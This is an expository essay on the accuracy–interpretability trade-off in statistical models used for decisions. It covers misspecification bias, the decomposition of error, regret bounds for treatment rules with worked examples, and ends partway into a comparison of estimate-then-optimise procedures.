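# The accuracy–interpretability trade-off when predictive models are used to make decisions

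## Why simple models stay biased and flexible models do not

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the idea that making a statistical model predict better makes it harder for a person to follow, and vice versa. It matters most where people act on the predictions. An oncologist deciding on chemotherapy, or a bank deciding on a loan, may consult a model fitted to past cases. The oncologist can read a formula with four terms and explain it to the patient, but she cannot do that with a model that averages the output of several hundred decision trees. Many writers treat that loss as necessary for better decisions. A widely shared chart of the trade-off, which *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) traces to the US defence research agency DARPA, has helped make the idea commonplace. The case for the trade-off, however, rests on statistical theory about models whose form does not match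 the true relationship.

### Predictions and decision rules

The data for a predictive model are past cases, each with recorded features X (such as a patient's age and the stage of a tumour) and a recorded outcome Y (such as survival after five years). A model is a function that takes the features and returns a predicted outcome. Fitting a model means searching a set of candidate functions, called the model class, for one whose predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. All straight lines form one class, and all decision trees of depth two, which reach a prediction after at most two yes-or-no questions, form another.

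A simple model comes from a small class of models that a person can read in full, such as short rules, shallow trees or linear formulas with few terms. A flexible model comes from a class that can approximate almost any relationship. Neural networks are flexible, and so are random forests, which average many deep trees, each grown with some randomness.

A prediction is not yet a decision. A decision rule assigns an action to every case on the strength of its features: chemotherapy for patients under 70 with stage III tumours, for instance, and for nobody else. The value of a rule is the average outcome that would result from applying it to everyone. If Y(a) stands for the outcome a case would have under action a, the value of a rule d is

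V(d) = E( Y(d(X)) ),

where E means the average over the population. The treatment effect is the difference an action makes to the expected outcome of a given case,

τ(x) = E( Y(1) | X = x ) − E( Y(0) | X = x ),

with 1 for treatment and 0 for none. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Analysts therefore estimate the two averages from different patients, which works only if patients with the same features received one treatment or the other for reasons unrelated to how they would have fared.

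If a higher outcome is better and treatment costs nothing, the rule with the highest value treats exactly those cases whose treatment effect is positive. To find such a rule, Shen, Geleijnse and Kaptein (2023), in *Making Accurate and Interpretable Treatment Decisions for Binary Outcomes*, fit a model for the outcome given features and treatment, predict the outcome under each action, and compare the predictions. With this method, good decisions seem to need good predictions, although the link between prediction error and lost value needs a separate argument.

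### Interpretability as a restriction on the model class

Researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable because, as Fazelpour explains, they want interpretability for different purposes, including trust, safety, procedural fairness and public accountability. A property that serves one purpose may do little for another, and audiences differ in what they can follow.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, get round the dispute by modelling only the act of demanding interpretability. Start with a class H. Someone judges each member of H interpretable or not, and the members that pass form a smaller class, H_I. An analyst who insists on interpretability fits within H_I, and one who does not fits within H. One inequality then follows from the fact that H_I is a part of H, whatever "interpretable" meant to the person who did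 the judging:

lowest error in H_I ≥ lowest error in H.

The best readable model is at most as accurate as the best model overall. This inequality does not imply a large gap, and the gap may be zero.

The device has limits, some of which Dziugaite and colleagues list. It treats interpretability as a yes-or-no matter, so it cannot represent disagreement between readers about whether a model is interpretable. It also does not cover explanation methods that an analyst can run on any finished model. These methods do not change the class of models, so they raise no trade-off with accuracy, though Fazelpour notes continuing doubts about how reliable their explanations are.

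Restricting the class can also make a good model harder to compute. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow an example about rules made of three clauses joined by "or", where each clause is a list of conditions joined by "and". Even when a readable rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm can find a low-error one in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The problem becomes easy if the analyst instead accepts a single long list of conditions, each combining three elementary ones. Such a list can reproduce any three-clause rule exactly, but it can be hard to read, because even ten yes-or-no features give 8,000 candidate conditions.

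### Noise, approximation error and estimation error

Whether the restricted class predicts worse in practice depends on where prediction error comes from. Write μ(x) for the average outcome among all cases with features x. Write f* for the member of the class closest to μ, and f̂ for the member that the fitting method returns after seeing n cases. If squared distance measures the error, then

E(Y − f̂(X))² = E(Y − μ(X))² + E(μ(X) − f*(X))² + E(f*(X) − f̂(X))²

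prediction error = noise + approximation error + estimation error.

Noise is the variation in outcomes among cases with identical features, and no function of those features can remove it. Approximation error is the distance from the truth to the best member of the class, and it does not depend on the sample. Estimation error arises because the analyst must search for that best member using a finite number of cases and usually finds only something close to it. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), these three terms add up exactly to the total error for linear classes, and more generally for convex classes whose best member lies in the interior. For other classes, a similar sum still gives an upper limit on the error.

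Statisticians often call approximation error "bias" and estimation error "variance". The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) treats the terms as interchangeable, whereas *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) says they are similar but not identical. Strictly, bias and variance describe how a fitted model behaves on average over repeated samples, though for least-squares lines the two pairs are nearly the same.

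A class is misspecified when it does not contain μ, so that its approximation error is above zero. More data cannot reduce this error, because they reduce only the estimation error. For yes-or-no predictions, Dziugaite and colleagues quote the standard result that, with high probability, the estimation error of the best-fitting classifier is at most of the order of √(v/n). Here v is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that members of the class can label in every possible way. A richer class has a larger v, so it needs more cases to reach the same bound. For any fixed class with a finite v, the bound shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving only noise and approximation error.

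Whether the small or the larger class of models predicts better therefore depends on sample size. The small class may well do better when there are few cases, because its lower estimation error more than offsets its higher approximation error. With very many cases, it can at best match the larger class, and only if its best model is as good as the larger class's best.

### What a misspecified model converges to

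Maximum likelihood is the standard method of choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The classical proofs that it finds the truth as data accumulate assume that the truth lies in the model class. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that without this assumption the estimates still converge under general conditions, but to a limit that may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. The limit is the member of the class closest to the true distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's). The usual significance tests also stop being valid.

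White credited Peter Huber and Robert Berk with raising the question of convergence earlier, in Berk's case for Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior distribution over the parameter values and updates it on the data to get a posterior distribution. If the model is correct, the posterior concentrates around the true value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that if the model is wrong, the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain several parameter values, and it need not settle into a fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to far larger classes of models and showed that the posterior concentrates near the members with the smallest divergence from the truth. Bayesian updating therefore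 does not correct for a wrong class, and when a single member is closest to the truth, the analyst grows steadily more confident in that member even though it is wrong.

As the sample grows, a line fitted by least squares approaches the straight line with the smallest average squared distance from μ. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) split the difference between an outcome and this line into noise and "nonlinearity", which is μ(x) minus the line. Over the whole population, the nonlinearity averages to zero and is uncorrelated with every feature, which makes it easy to overlook. But at any particular x it is a fixed error, so the prediction for every patient with those features is wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

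The best line also depends on which cases are common, because least squares averages over the population. The line fits best where cases are dense and may fit badly where they are few. Berk and colleagues give the example of an imagined study of income and education. Suppose the same curve relates income to education for men and women, but the two groups differ in how much education they typically have. Lines fitted to each group will have different slopes, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that education pays differently for women. If the relationship were a straight line, the best line would be the same wherever the cases fell. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends this contrast to any kind of regression by defining a model as misspecified if its best-fitting parameters depend on the distribution of the features.

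### A worked example

Let the truth be Y = X² plus noise of variance 1, with X spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) works out the best line. Its slope is the covariance of X with X² divided by the variance of X, and that covariance is zero, because the falling half of the parabola cancels the rising half. Its height is the average of X², which is 1/3. The best line is therefore flat, at 1/3, and its approximation error is the variance of X²:

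E(X⁴) − (E(X²))² = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089.

More data does not remove that error, and confidence intervals do not reveal it, because they measure only how precisely the data locate the best line. With 100 cases, a typical 95 percent interval for the line's height at X = 0 runs from about 0.13 to 0.54. With 10,000 cases, it runs from 0.31 to 0.35. The true average outcome at X = 0 is 0, so the extra 9,900 cases only tighten the interval around a wrong answer. The interval for the slope also narrows to within 0.04 of zero, and an analyst might confidently report that X hardly matters. Robust standard errors, which *Linear Model and Extensions* and Berk and colleagues both recommend for misspecified models, make such intervals correct for the best line but do not bring that line any closer to the parabola.

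The table compares the line with a flexible model that has 20 parameters and can represent the true relationship exactly, such as a formula with a constant, X, X² and 17 other terms. It gives each model's error beyond the noise. When the noise has variance 1, estimation error is roughly the number of parameters divided by n.

| Cases (n) | Line, 2 parameters | Flexible model, 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
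| 100 | 0.089 + 0.020 = 0.109 | 0.200 |
| 200 | 0.089 + 0.010 = 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 + 0.002 = 0.091 | 0.020 |
| Without limit | 0.089 | 0 |

At 100 cases the line predicts better even though it is the wrong model, with little more than half the excess error of the flexible model. Their errors are equal when 4/45 + 2/n = 20/n, at about n = 200, and by 1,000 cases the flexible model has less than a quarter of the line's excess error. Including the noise, which neither model can reduce, total error at 1,000 cases is 1.020 for the flexible model and 1.091 for the line, an improvement of about 6.5 percent. Whether that improvement is worth having depends on the decision.

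All these figures are first-order approximations, reliable when n is large compared with the number of parameters. At 100 cases, the rule understates the flexible model's error. It also slightly understates the line's error, because the fit of a misspecified line varies with which values of X are sampled. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) includes this extra variation among the consequences of nonlinearity. Accounting for it gives about 2.2/n for the line instead of 2/n. The actual crossing can come well after 200 cases if the flexible class is unstable, as high-degree polynomials are.

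The number of cases the flexible model needs to catch up also depends on the population. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, the best line is −1/6 + X, which follows that half of the parabola quite closely. The approximation error drops to 1/180, about 0.006, and the flexible model needs about 3,240 cases to catch up. If X is uniform between −1 and 0, the best line has a slope of −1. The same parabola therefore gives a rising, falling or flat best line depending on the population, and the line's approximation error varies sixteenfold.

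In this example, the analyst could simply add X² to the line. The formula would have three parameters, remain readable, and beat both competitors in the table from about a dozen cases on. With one feature, a plot of the line's errors against X would show the curve once there were enough cases to see through the noise. This remedy is much less dependable with many features. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes a simulated problem with seven features in which standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He also reports that William Cleveland, a pioneer of residual plots, admitted that they cannot uncover lack of fit beyond four or five dimensions. Berk and colleagues add that repeatedly repairing a model on the same data tends to overfit those data and invalidate later inference. The case against simple models therefore rests on a mathematical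 claim and also on the practical claim that analysts seldom know which simple class would contain the truth.

### Why counting parameters is not enough

Many successful neural networks have more parameters than training cases, so estimation error cannot always equal the number of parameters divided by n. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As the number of parameters rises, error on new cases first falls, then climbs to a peak near the point where the parameters equal the cases and the model can reproduce its training data exactly. Beyond the peak, error falls again. They found the pattern in linear regression, trees, boosting (which fits trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the ones before) and neural networks.

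Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reran the experiments that did not involve neural networks, mainly on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They found that the way parameters were added changed at the peak. In the tree experiment, the count first rises because a single tree gains more leaves. Once the tree has as many leaves as the data allow, the count can rise further only if the experimenter averages several trees. Plotted separately, each way of adding parameters produces a curve that either has one valley or declines steadily. Curth and colleagues could shift the peak or make it vanish by switching from leaves to trees at a different point.

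In linear regression, when parameters outnumber cases, infinitely many formulas fit the data exactly, and analysts usually pick the one with the smallest coefficients. Curth and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to fitting only n parameters, where n is the number of cases, on n combined features that become more informative as raw features are added. They also define an effective number of parameters, which reflects how heavily each new prediction depends on individual training outcomes. When error is plotted against this number, the double descent curves return to the familiar U shape.

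The 20 in the worked example should therefore be an effective number of parameters. A forest with a million leaves may behave like a model with far fewer parameters, because averaging steadies its predictions. If anything, this helps the case for flexible models, which can have low approximation error without the estimation error expected from their raw size. The reanalysis does not cover deep neural networks, where the pattern Belkin and colleagues described may still need another explanation.

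### Two places to impose simplicity

The advice to "use a simple model" is ambiguous when the aim is a decision. It can mean that the model of outcomes should be simple, so the analyst fits a line or a small tree to Y and derives the actions from its predictions. It can also mean that the decision rule should be simple enough for the people who apply it to read, while the predictions behind it can come from any model.

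A simple outcome model can miss a simple decision rule, as the parabola shows. Let X² now be the treatment effect, and let treatment cost 0.36 on the same scale. Treatment is worth its cost when X² exceeds 0.36, that is, when X is below −0.6 or above 0.6. This rule is easy to read, but a straight-line model of the treatment effect will never lead to it. The best line puts the effect at 1/3 for everyone, which is less than the cost, so nobody gets the treatment. The loss here comes entirely from simplifying the outcome model, since the correct rule is already simple.

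A class of decision rules can also be too small. If a clinic permits only rules with a single cut-off, its best option is to treat patients with X above 0.6, which misses half of those who would benefit. More data would not remove this loss either. The loss is in the value of the decisions, and it need not match the error of any prediction.

Shen and colleagues use a flexible model to estimate outcomes and a simple one to express the rule, so neither model has to be both accurate and readable. Their statement that linear and logistic regression have "uncorrectable bias" refers to the outcome model. These regressions miss curved relationships and interactions between treatment and features, which leads to worse treatment decisions, and only a wider class of models can reduce the bias.

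### The argument

The best-known statement of the trade-off comes from the same essay by Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley. He divided his profession into two cultures. One, to which he assigned 98 percent of statisticians, assumes that a particular kind of formula generated the data and estimates its parameters. The other treats the mechanism as unknown and judges a model by its accuracy on new cases. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On data about printed letters, the error rate was 12.4 percent for a single tree and 3.4 percent for a forest, but on data about diabetes the difference was much smaller, 25.3 percent against 24.2.

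Breiman called the conflict the Occam dilemma and summed it up in the sentence "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", a generalisation that Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, rejects. His comparison is also weaker evidence about bias than it looks. A large single tree already belongs to a flexible class, and much of what a forest gains over it comes from averaging, which lowers estimation error. The argument from misspecification is a separate one, and in its general form it has four premises:

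1. Simple model classes are misspecified. Real outcomes rarely follow a straight line or a tree with two questions, so a class small enough to read almost never contains the truth.
2. Data cannot remove the resulting bias. As cases accumulate, the fitted model approaches the best approximation in its class and stays there.
3. Bias in prediction causes worse actions, because an analyst who compares biased predictions will put some actions in the wrong order.
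4. Flexible models avoid the bias, given enough cases, but nobody can read them.

Therefore anyone who has plenty of data and wants the best decisions must rely on a model that nobody can read.

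## How errors in prediction become wrong decisions

The argument's third premise, that biased predictions cause worse actions, links prediction error to regret. Regret is the value of the best possible rule minus the value of the rule in use, so it measures what people lose by acting on the predictions. Statisticians who study treatment rules have proved an inequality between prediction error and regret, but only in one direction.

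### Value, regret and the plug-in rule

Suppose a randomised trial gave each patient one of several treatments. Write μ(x, a) for the average outcome of patients with features x under treatment a, and p(a | x) for the probability with which the trial assigned a to such patients. Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance Guarantees for Individualized Treatment Rules*, start from a formula that recovers the value of any rule d from the trial:

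V(d) = E( 1[A = d(X)] · Y / p(A | X) ).

Here A is the treatment a patient actually received. The indicator 1[A = d(X)] equals 1 for patients who happened to receive what the rule would have given them, and 0 for everyone else. Dividing by p makes up for the patients who drop out of the sum: someone who had a one-in-four chance of that treatment counts four times. Averaging among patients with the same features then gives

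V(d) = E( μ(X, d(X)) ).

This average is highest when the rule picks, for every x, the action with the largest μ(x, a). The regret of any other rule is

R(d) = E( max μ(X, a) − μ(X, d(X)) ),

where the maximum runs over the actions. With two actions, the difference inside the brackets is zero wherever the rule picks the better one, and equals the size of the treatment effect, |τ(X)|, wherever it picks the worse one. Regret is thus a count of wrong actions in which each weighs as much as it costs.

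Shen and colleagues replace the unknown μ with a fitted model μ̂. Statisticians call the result the plug-in rule.

### The bound

The basic inequality comes from an earlier paper by Murphy, and Qian and Murphy build on it:

R(d̂) ≤ 2 √S √( L(μ̂) − L(μ) ).

The left side is the regret of the plug-in rule d̂. L(μ̂) is the mean squared error of the model's predictions, and L(μ) is the part of that error due to noise. The difference between them is the excess prediction error, which is the sum of approximation error and estimation error. 1/S is the lowest probability with which the trial assigned any treatment to any kind of patient, so S is 2 if a fair coin decided between two treatments.

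When a plug-in rule picks the wrong action for a case, the model's predicted value must be too high for that action, too low for the best one, or both. The two errors together must be at least as large as the true difference between the actions, so the loss on that case is at most twice the larger error. Average regret is therefore at most twice the average of that larger error. An average never exceeds the root mean square, which is why the bound contains a square root.

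The factor √S is needed because prediction error weights each action by how often the trial used it. If only one patient in a hundred received a treatment, errors about that treatment barely affect L, yet the fitted rule may recommend it to everyone. In that trial S is 100 and the multiplier 2√S is 20, compared with about 2.8 in the coin-toss trial.

If the excess error goes to zero, so does the regret. For a linear model of the right form, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. For a misspecified model class, the excess error levels off at the approximation error, and the bound on regret levels off too.

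Many statisticians took this as a reason to use flexible models. Logan, Sparapani and colleagues (2017), in *Decision making and uncertainty quantification for individualized treatments*, cite Qian and Murphy to say that accurate prediction is sufficient for a good rule, and list the methods that followed, including boosting, random forests and kernel regression. Their own method adds up the predictions of many small trees, typically 200. Across 23 simulated problems with 500 training cases each, its rules performed best or close to best among the methods they compared, which is good evidence that flexible prediction can work well. But even if accurate prediction is sufficient, a model with large errors might also give a good rule.

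An analyst also cannot use the bound to calculate how much a particular rule loses, because the excess error depends on the unknown μ. Qian and Murphy leave a computable version as an open problem.

### Why few close calls mean little regret

The square root makes the basic bound pessimistic: cutting the excess error a hundredfold cuts the bound only tenfold. Qian and Murphy improve on this by taking into account how many cases are close calls. For each x, let the gap be the difference in average outcome between the best action and the next best. (Cases for which all actions do equally well do not count, because no choice there is wrong.) The margin condition requires, for some constants C and α and every ε > 0,

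P( gap(X) ≤ ε ) ≤ C ε^α.

With α = 0 and C = 1 this demands nothing. With α = 1 the permitted share of close calls halves whenever ε halves. Qian and Murphy give the example of X uniform on [−1, 1] and a mean response of X times the action, where the action is +1 or −1. The gap is 2|X|, the share of cases with a gap below ε is ε/2, and so α = 1. The improved bound is

R(d̂) ≤ C′ ( L(μ̂) − L(μ) )^((1+α)/(2+α)),

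where C′ depends on S, C and α. The exponent is 1/2 at α = 0, 2/3 at α = 1, and approaches 1 as α grows. A hundredfold cut in excess error lowers the bound about 22-fold at α = 1.

Suppose the choice between two actions depends on whether an effect is above a threshold. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) gives a two-line proof that if the estimated and true effects lead to different actions, the threshold must lie between them, so the true effect is no further from the threshold than the size of the error. If no estimate is off by more than δ, wrong actions can occur only in cases where the true effect is within δ of the threshold, and the loss in each is at most δ. Regret is therefore at most δ times the share of such cases. If that share is at most C δ^α, regret is at most C δ^(1+α). Reducing δ lowers both the share of cases that can receive the wrong action and the maximum loss in each.

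Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) work out an example in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* with the same uniform X and the same gap of 2|X|. A model whose cut-off is off by θ makes the wrong decision in a fraction θ/2 of cases. The average loss in those cases is θ, so the regret is θ²/2, and an error of 0.1 gives a regret of 0.005. If least squares estimates the cut-off from n cases with noise variance σ², the expected regret is σ²/(2n), which falls much faster than 1/√n.

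*Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (Luedtke and Chambaz, 2017) gives both versions of the result. When the error is a mean square, as in Qian and Murphy's bound, the exponent is (1+α)/(2+α). When it is the largest error over all x, regret is of the order of that error to the power 1+α. The mean-square version is weaker because the average can be small even when the errors on close calls are large.

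If every gap exceeds some fixed ε, Qian and Murphy's bound becomes 4S times the excess error divided by ε, with no root. This condition always holds when X takes finitely many values, although ε may then be tiny. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar result for a learner that must act while it gathers data. If the linear model's bias from misspecification is small compared with the smallest gap divided by √d, where d is the number of features, the guarantee on total regret is as good as for a correct model, up to logarithmic factors.

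These results are more reassuring for a particular problem than for all possible problems. Hu and colleagues argue that any real problem generally satisfies the margin condition with some α above zero, so analysts will see the faster rates in practice. Luedtke and Chambaz point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large for populations with many cases near the boundary. A guarantee that covers all populations therefore cannot improve on 1/√n without assuming a margin.

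### A line that predicts best and decides badly

The bounds limit how much a rule can lose, but they do not show that the most accurate model in a class gives the best rule in that class. Qian and Murphy show with a toy example that it need not. X is uniform on [−1, 1], the trial assigns the actions +1 and −1 with equal probability, and the mean response is

μ(X, A) = (X − 1/3)² A.

The square is never negative, so +1 is at least as good as −1 for everyone. The best rule always picks +1, and its value is the average of (X − 1/3)², which is 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9, or 36/81.

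The analyst fits a linear model with a constant, X, A and the product XA. In the limit of unlimited data, the constant and the coefficient of X vanish. The coefficient of A becomes the average of (X − 1/3)², or 4/9, and the coefficient of XA becomes −2/3. The fitted model is

μ̂(X, A) = (4/9 − 2X/3) A,

and its plug-in rule picks +1 as long as 4/9 − 2X/3 is positive, that is, for X below 2/3. Above 2/3 it picks −1, which is wrong. One case in six lies there, and each loses twice (X − 1/3)², which averages about 0.52. The total loss is 7/81, and the rule's value is 29/81.

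A linear model can produce the best rule, which is +1 for everybody, with any positive coefficient on A and none on XA. The fitted model misses this rule because (X − 1/3)² rises to 16/9 at the left end of the range. To follow that rise, the line must slope steeply downwards, and at the right end it falls to −2/9, where the true value is 4/9. The large responses on the left determine the slope, although choosing the correct action there doesn't require an accurate estimate.

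The gap between the line and the truth is X² − 1/3, exactly as it was for the parabola and its flat line, so the excess prediction error is again 4/45, or about 0.089. With S = 2 the basic bound gives

2 √2 √(4/45) ≈ 0.84,

nearly ten times the true loss of 0.086. A rule that gave everyone the wrong action would lose 8/9, about 0.89, and a coin toss would lose 0.44. So in this case the bound rules out almost nothing. The margin condition hardly helps. The gap is 2(X − 1/3)², which stays close to zero over a fairly wide stretch around 1/3, so α is only 1/2 and the improved bound comes to about 0.82.

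The derivation shows where the slack arises. In the table, "error" means the distance between the estimated and true treatment effects.

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| True regret | 0.086 |
| Average error, counting only cases with the wrong action | 0.123 |
| Average error, counting all cases | 0.513 |
| Root mean square error, all cases | 0.596 |
| Basic bound, with the factor √S | 0.843 |

The largest increase, more than fourfold, comes from counting errors on cases where the action was right anyway. Using the average error instead of the root mean square, as Hu and colleagues do in one of their bounds, lowers the limit to 0.513 but leaves most of the slack. Any bound that depends only on the overall size of the errors has this weakness, because it ignores which cases they occur in.

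A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the analyst leaves XA out of the model. The best fit is then 4/9 times A, a flat line with an excess error of 32/135, about 0.237, and its plug-in rule is right for every case. Adding XA cuts the excess error by more than 60 percent but makes one action in six wrong. The analyst can avoid these wrong actions without removing the slope entirely. The model (1/2 − X/2) A has an excess error of 0.101, only slightly above the minimum of 0.089, and its plug-in rule also selects +1 for every X below 1.

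### Wrong predictions, right decisions

Qian and Murphy use the same example to show that no inequality can hold in the opposite direction. For any θ above zero, whether 4/9 or 1,000, the model θA gives a rule with no regret. Its prediction error can still be arbitrarily large, so a large error is not evidence of a bad rule.

Many real decisions depend on whether a predicted risk is above a threshold. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses the example of an American guideline on preventing breast cancer, which recommends considering a drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk is above 1.66 percent. If her true risk is 4 percent and the model predicts 10 percent, the recommendation does not change. If her true risk is 1.7 percent and the model predicts 1.6 percent, the recommendation changes, even though the error is sixty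 times smaller. Even this error matters little if the drug's benefits and harms balance at the threshold, because a woman just above it has almost nothing to lose whether or not she takes the drug.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, give the example of a firm that wants to send an offer to customers if it would raise their chance of buying by at least one percentage point. Overstating the effect on customers above that threshold, or understating it on customers below, does not change who receives the offer. The paper also tests a more extreme case, using records of nearly 14 million users whom an advertiser had randomly shown or not shown an advertisement. One decision tree estimated the advertisement's effect on each user. Another predicted how likely each user was to buy without seeing it, and was trained only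 on the 15 percent of users who had not seen it. The second tree's outputs are wrong as estimates of the effect, but when each tree was used to choose whom to target among users held back for testing, the second gained at least as many sales for any given number of advertisements. Targeting likely buyers works when they are also the people whom advertising influences, and it would fail if the advertisement mostly persuaded unlikely buyers.

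A model can also be wrong about everything that the action does not change and still lead to the right decision. For example, age may affect survival in a complicated way that is the same under either drug. A model that gets this effect wrong will predict survival badly, but the error is the same for both drugs, so it cancels when the analyst compares them. Qian and Murphy prove that their improved bound still holds if the excess error counts only mistakes in the treatment-effect part of the model. They note that this part may be very simple even when the outcome is not.

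A depression trial compared a drug, a form of psychotherapy and the two combined, and the combination did significantly better than either alone. From 50 recorded features of 656 patients, a method that penalises extra terms produced a rule that used none of the features and gave everyone the combination. The rule from ordinary least squares used all 50 and would have withheld the combination from 227 patients. Nobody knows which rule would lead to better outcomes on average, since the best treatment for each patient is unknown, but the extra complexity of the least-squares rule may well have come from fitting noise.

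### Which side of the threshold

Bias and variance also combine differently in a decision than in a prediction. They add up in a prediction's squared error, but they affect a decision only through the probability that the estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

If the true effect of treatment on a patient is 0.5, the right decision is to treat. A biased model whose estimates centre on 0.1, with a standard error of 0.3, gives a negative estimate, and so the wrong decision, in about 37 percent of samples. With a hundred times as many cases, the standard error falls to 0.03 and the decision is almost always right, even though the estimate is still far too low. If the bias is slightly larger, so that the estimates centre on −0.1, the decision is wrong in 63 percent of small samples and in practically all large ones. A modest change in bias can therefore determine whether more data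 makes the decision for this patient almost always right or almost always wrong.

Fernández-Loría and Provost describe these two situations and a third, in which bias helps. If the estimates centre on 0.9, about 0.1 percent of small samples lead to the wrong action, compared with 5 percent for an unbiased model with the same standard error. Fernández-Loría and Provost discuss bias from data in which treated and untreated people differ in unrecorded ways, but the same reasoning applies to bias from a misspecified model class. Exaggerating large effects is harmless, though an analyst seldom knows the direction of the bias beforehand.

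Dominitz and Manski find a related effect in calculations for a planner who treats people when the predicted probability of some event exceeds a threshold. They judge each method by its maximum regret, the most it could lose under any state of the world that the planner considers possible. Maximum regret goes to zero as data accumulate if the model is correct and the thresholds are right, but it generally does not if the model is misspecified. In some settings, a misspecified model has lower maximum regret with a moderate sample than with unlimited data. This happens because, when the estimate from unlimited data would be on the wrong side of the threshold, sampling noise sometimes pushes the estimate to the correct side.

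### How common the problem is

The problem in the toy example also occurs with models more complex than straight lines. In *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) prove that for any class of neural networks with a fixed architecture, there is some true treatment effect outside the class for which the most accurate network gives a worse decision rule than another network in the class. They explain that, as in the toy example, squared error rewards accuracy far from the decision boundary, where the best action is already clear. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, not how often they arise or how much worse the decisions are. It also applies to flexible models whenever an analyst restricts them or smooths them heavily.

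If the class does contain the true effect, the conflict disappears in large samples. According to *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), Hirano and Porter showed that when the effect can be estimated with an error of order 1/√n, acting on the sign of an efficient estimate does as well in the worst case as any other method, provided the sample is large.

Simulations suggest that how much harm the wrong model class does depends heavily on the problem. Hu and colleagues simulated a traveller choosing a route across a grid of 40 road segments, where travel costs depended on five features through a polynomial of degree five. A plug-in rule based on a linear model in the five features still had clear regret when the sample reached 1,000 cases. With a flexible kernel method instead, regret approached zero and was only slightly higher than with a model that had exactly the right terms.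 In this problem, biased predictions did lead to worse decisions, as the premise holds.

In Dominitz and Manski's calculations, the maximum regret from using a misspecified model depends on what the planner knows about how risk varies with a feature. They take one feature with four possible values and compare a correct model with four misspecified ones, including a straight line and a logistic curve. If risk may vary with the feature in any way, the misspecified models have large maximum regret. If the planner knows that risk never falls as the feature rises, their maximum regret is often close to zero. This requires the planner to choose thresholds to suit the model, because the right threshold for a correct model may be wrong for a misspecified one. A typical risk score, in which more of a risk factor means more danger, is therefore a favourable case for simple models, unlike the parabola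 in the earlier examples.

*Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (Fang, Chen and Liu, 2026) extends the bound to patients who care about more than the average outcome, for instance about how bad the worst tenth of outcomes would be. The analyst estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under each treatment, computes a score from it, and picks the treatment with the better score. Regret, measured in that score, is at most twice the largest error in any score, and is again smaller when close calls are rare. In the toy example this bound is 4/3, which is more than any rule could lose. Fang and colleagues also warn that the best overall estimate of a distribution need not give the best decisions, because a method may fit the middle of the distribution well but miss the bad outcomes the patient wants to avoid.

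The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Low prediction error guarantees low regret, as long as the cases resemble those in the data and the data include enough trials of every action. High prediction error does not by itself imply high regret, because bias does harm only where it moves an estimate across the decision threshold, and then only in proportion to the stakes. When the model class is misspecified, its most accurate model may not give the best decision rule available in the class. Some of the value lost by using a simple model may therefore come from fitting it to predict outcomes, and not from its simplicity. In Qian and Murphy's example, the fitting accounts for the whole loss of 7/81.

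## Fitting a simple model to the decision instead of the prediction

In Qian and Murphy's example, some linear model produces the best decision rule, but least squares picks a different one, whose rule has a value of only 29/81. An analyst can try to avoid that kind of loss by choosing, from the same simple class, the model whose decisions would have turned out best on past cases, rather than the one with the most accurate predictions. Operations researchers, who study decisions such as how much stock to order or which route to drive, have worked out when this helps.

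### Three procedures

Suppose a decision w has a cost c(w, z) that depends on something nobody knows in advance, such as tomorrow's demand z. The analyst has n past values of z and wants the decision with the lowest expected cost. She also has a simple class of models, each of which is a probability distribution for z with its own parameter value θ. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three ways of getting from the data to a decision:

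1. Estimate then optimise. Find the θ that makes the past values most probable, then take the decision with the lowest expected cost under that model. This is the plug-in rule again.
2. Integrated estimation and optimisation. For every θ, work out the decision w(θ) that would be best if the model with that θ were true. Compute what w(θ) would have cost on average over the past cases, and keep the θ with the lowest figure.
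3. Sample average approximation. Use no model at all. Compute what each possible decision would have cost on average over the past cases, and take the cheapest.

The integrated method minimises (1/n) Σ c(w(θ), zᵢ) over θ, and the sample-average method minimises (1/n) Σ c(w, zᵢ) over w. The only difference is that the integrated method is restricted to decisions that are optimal under some model in the class.

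### A stock-ordering example

A shop orders goods each morning before it knows the day's demand. It loses 1 for each unsold unit and 1 for each unit it is short. Ordering one more unit saves 1 if demand exceeds the order and loses 1 otherwise, so the best order is the median of demand.

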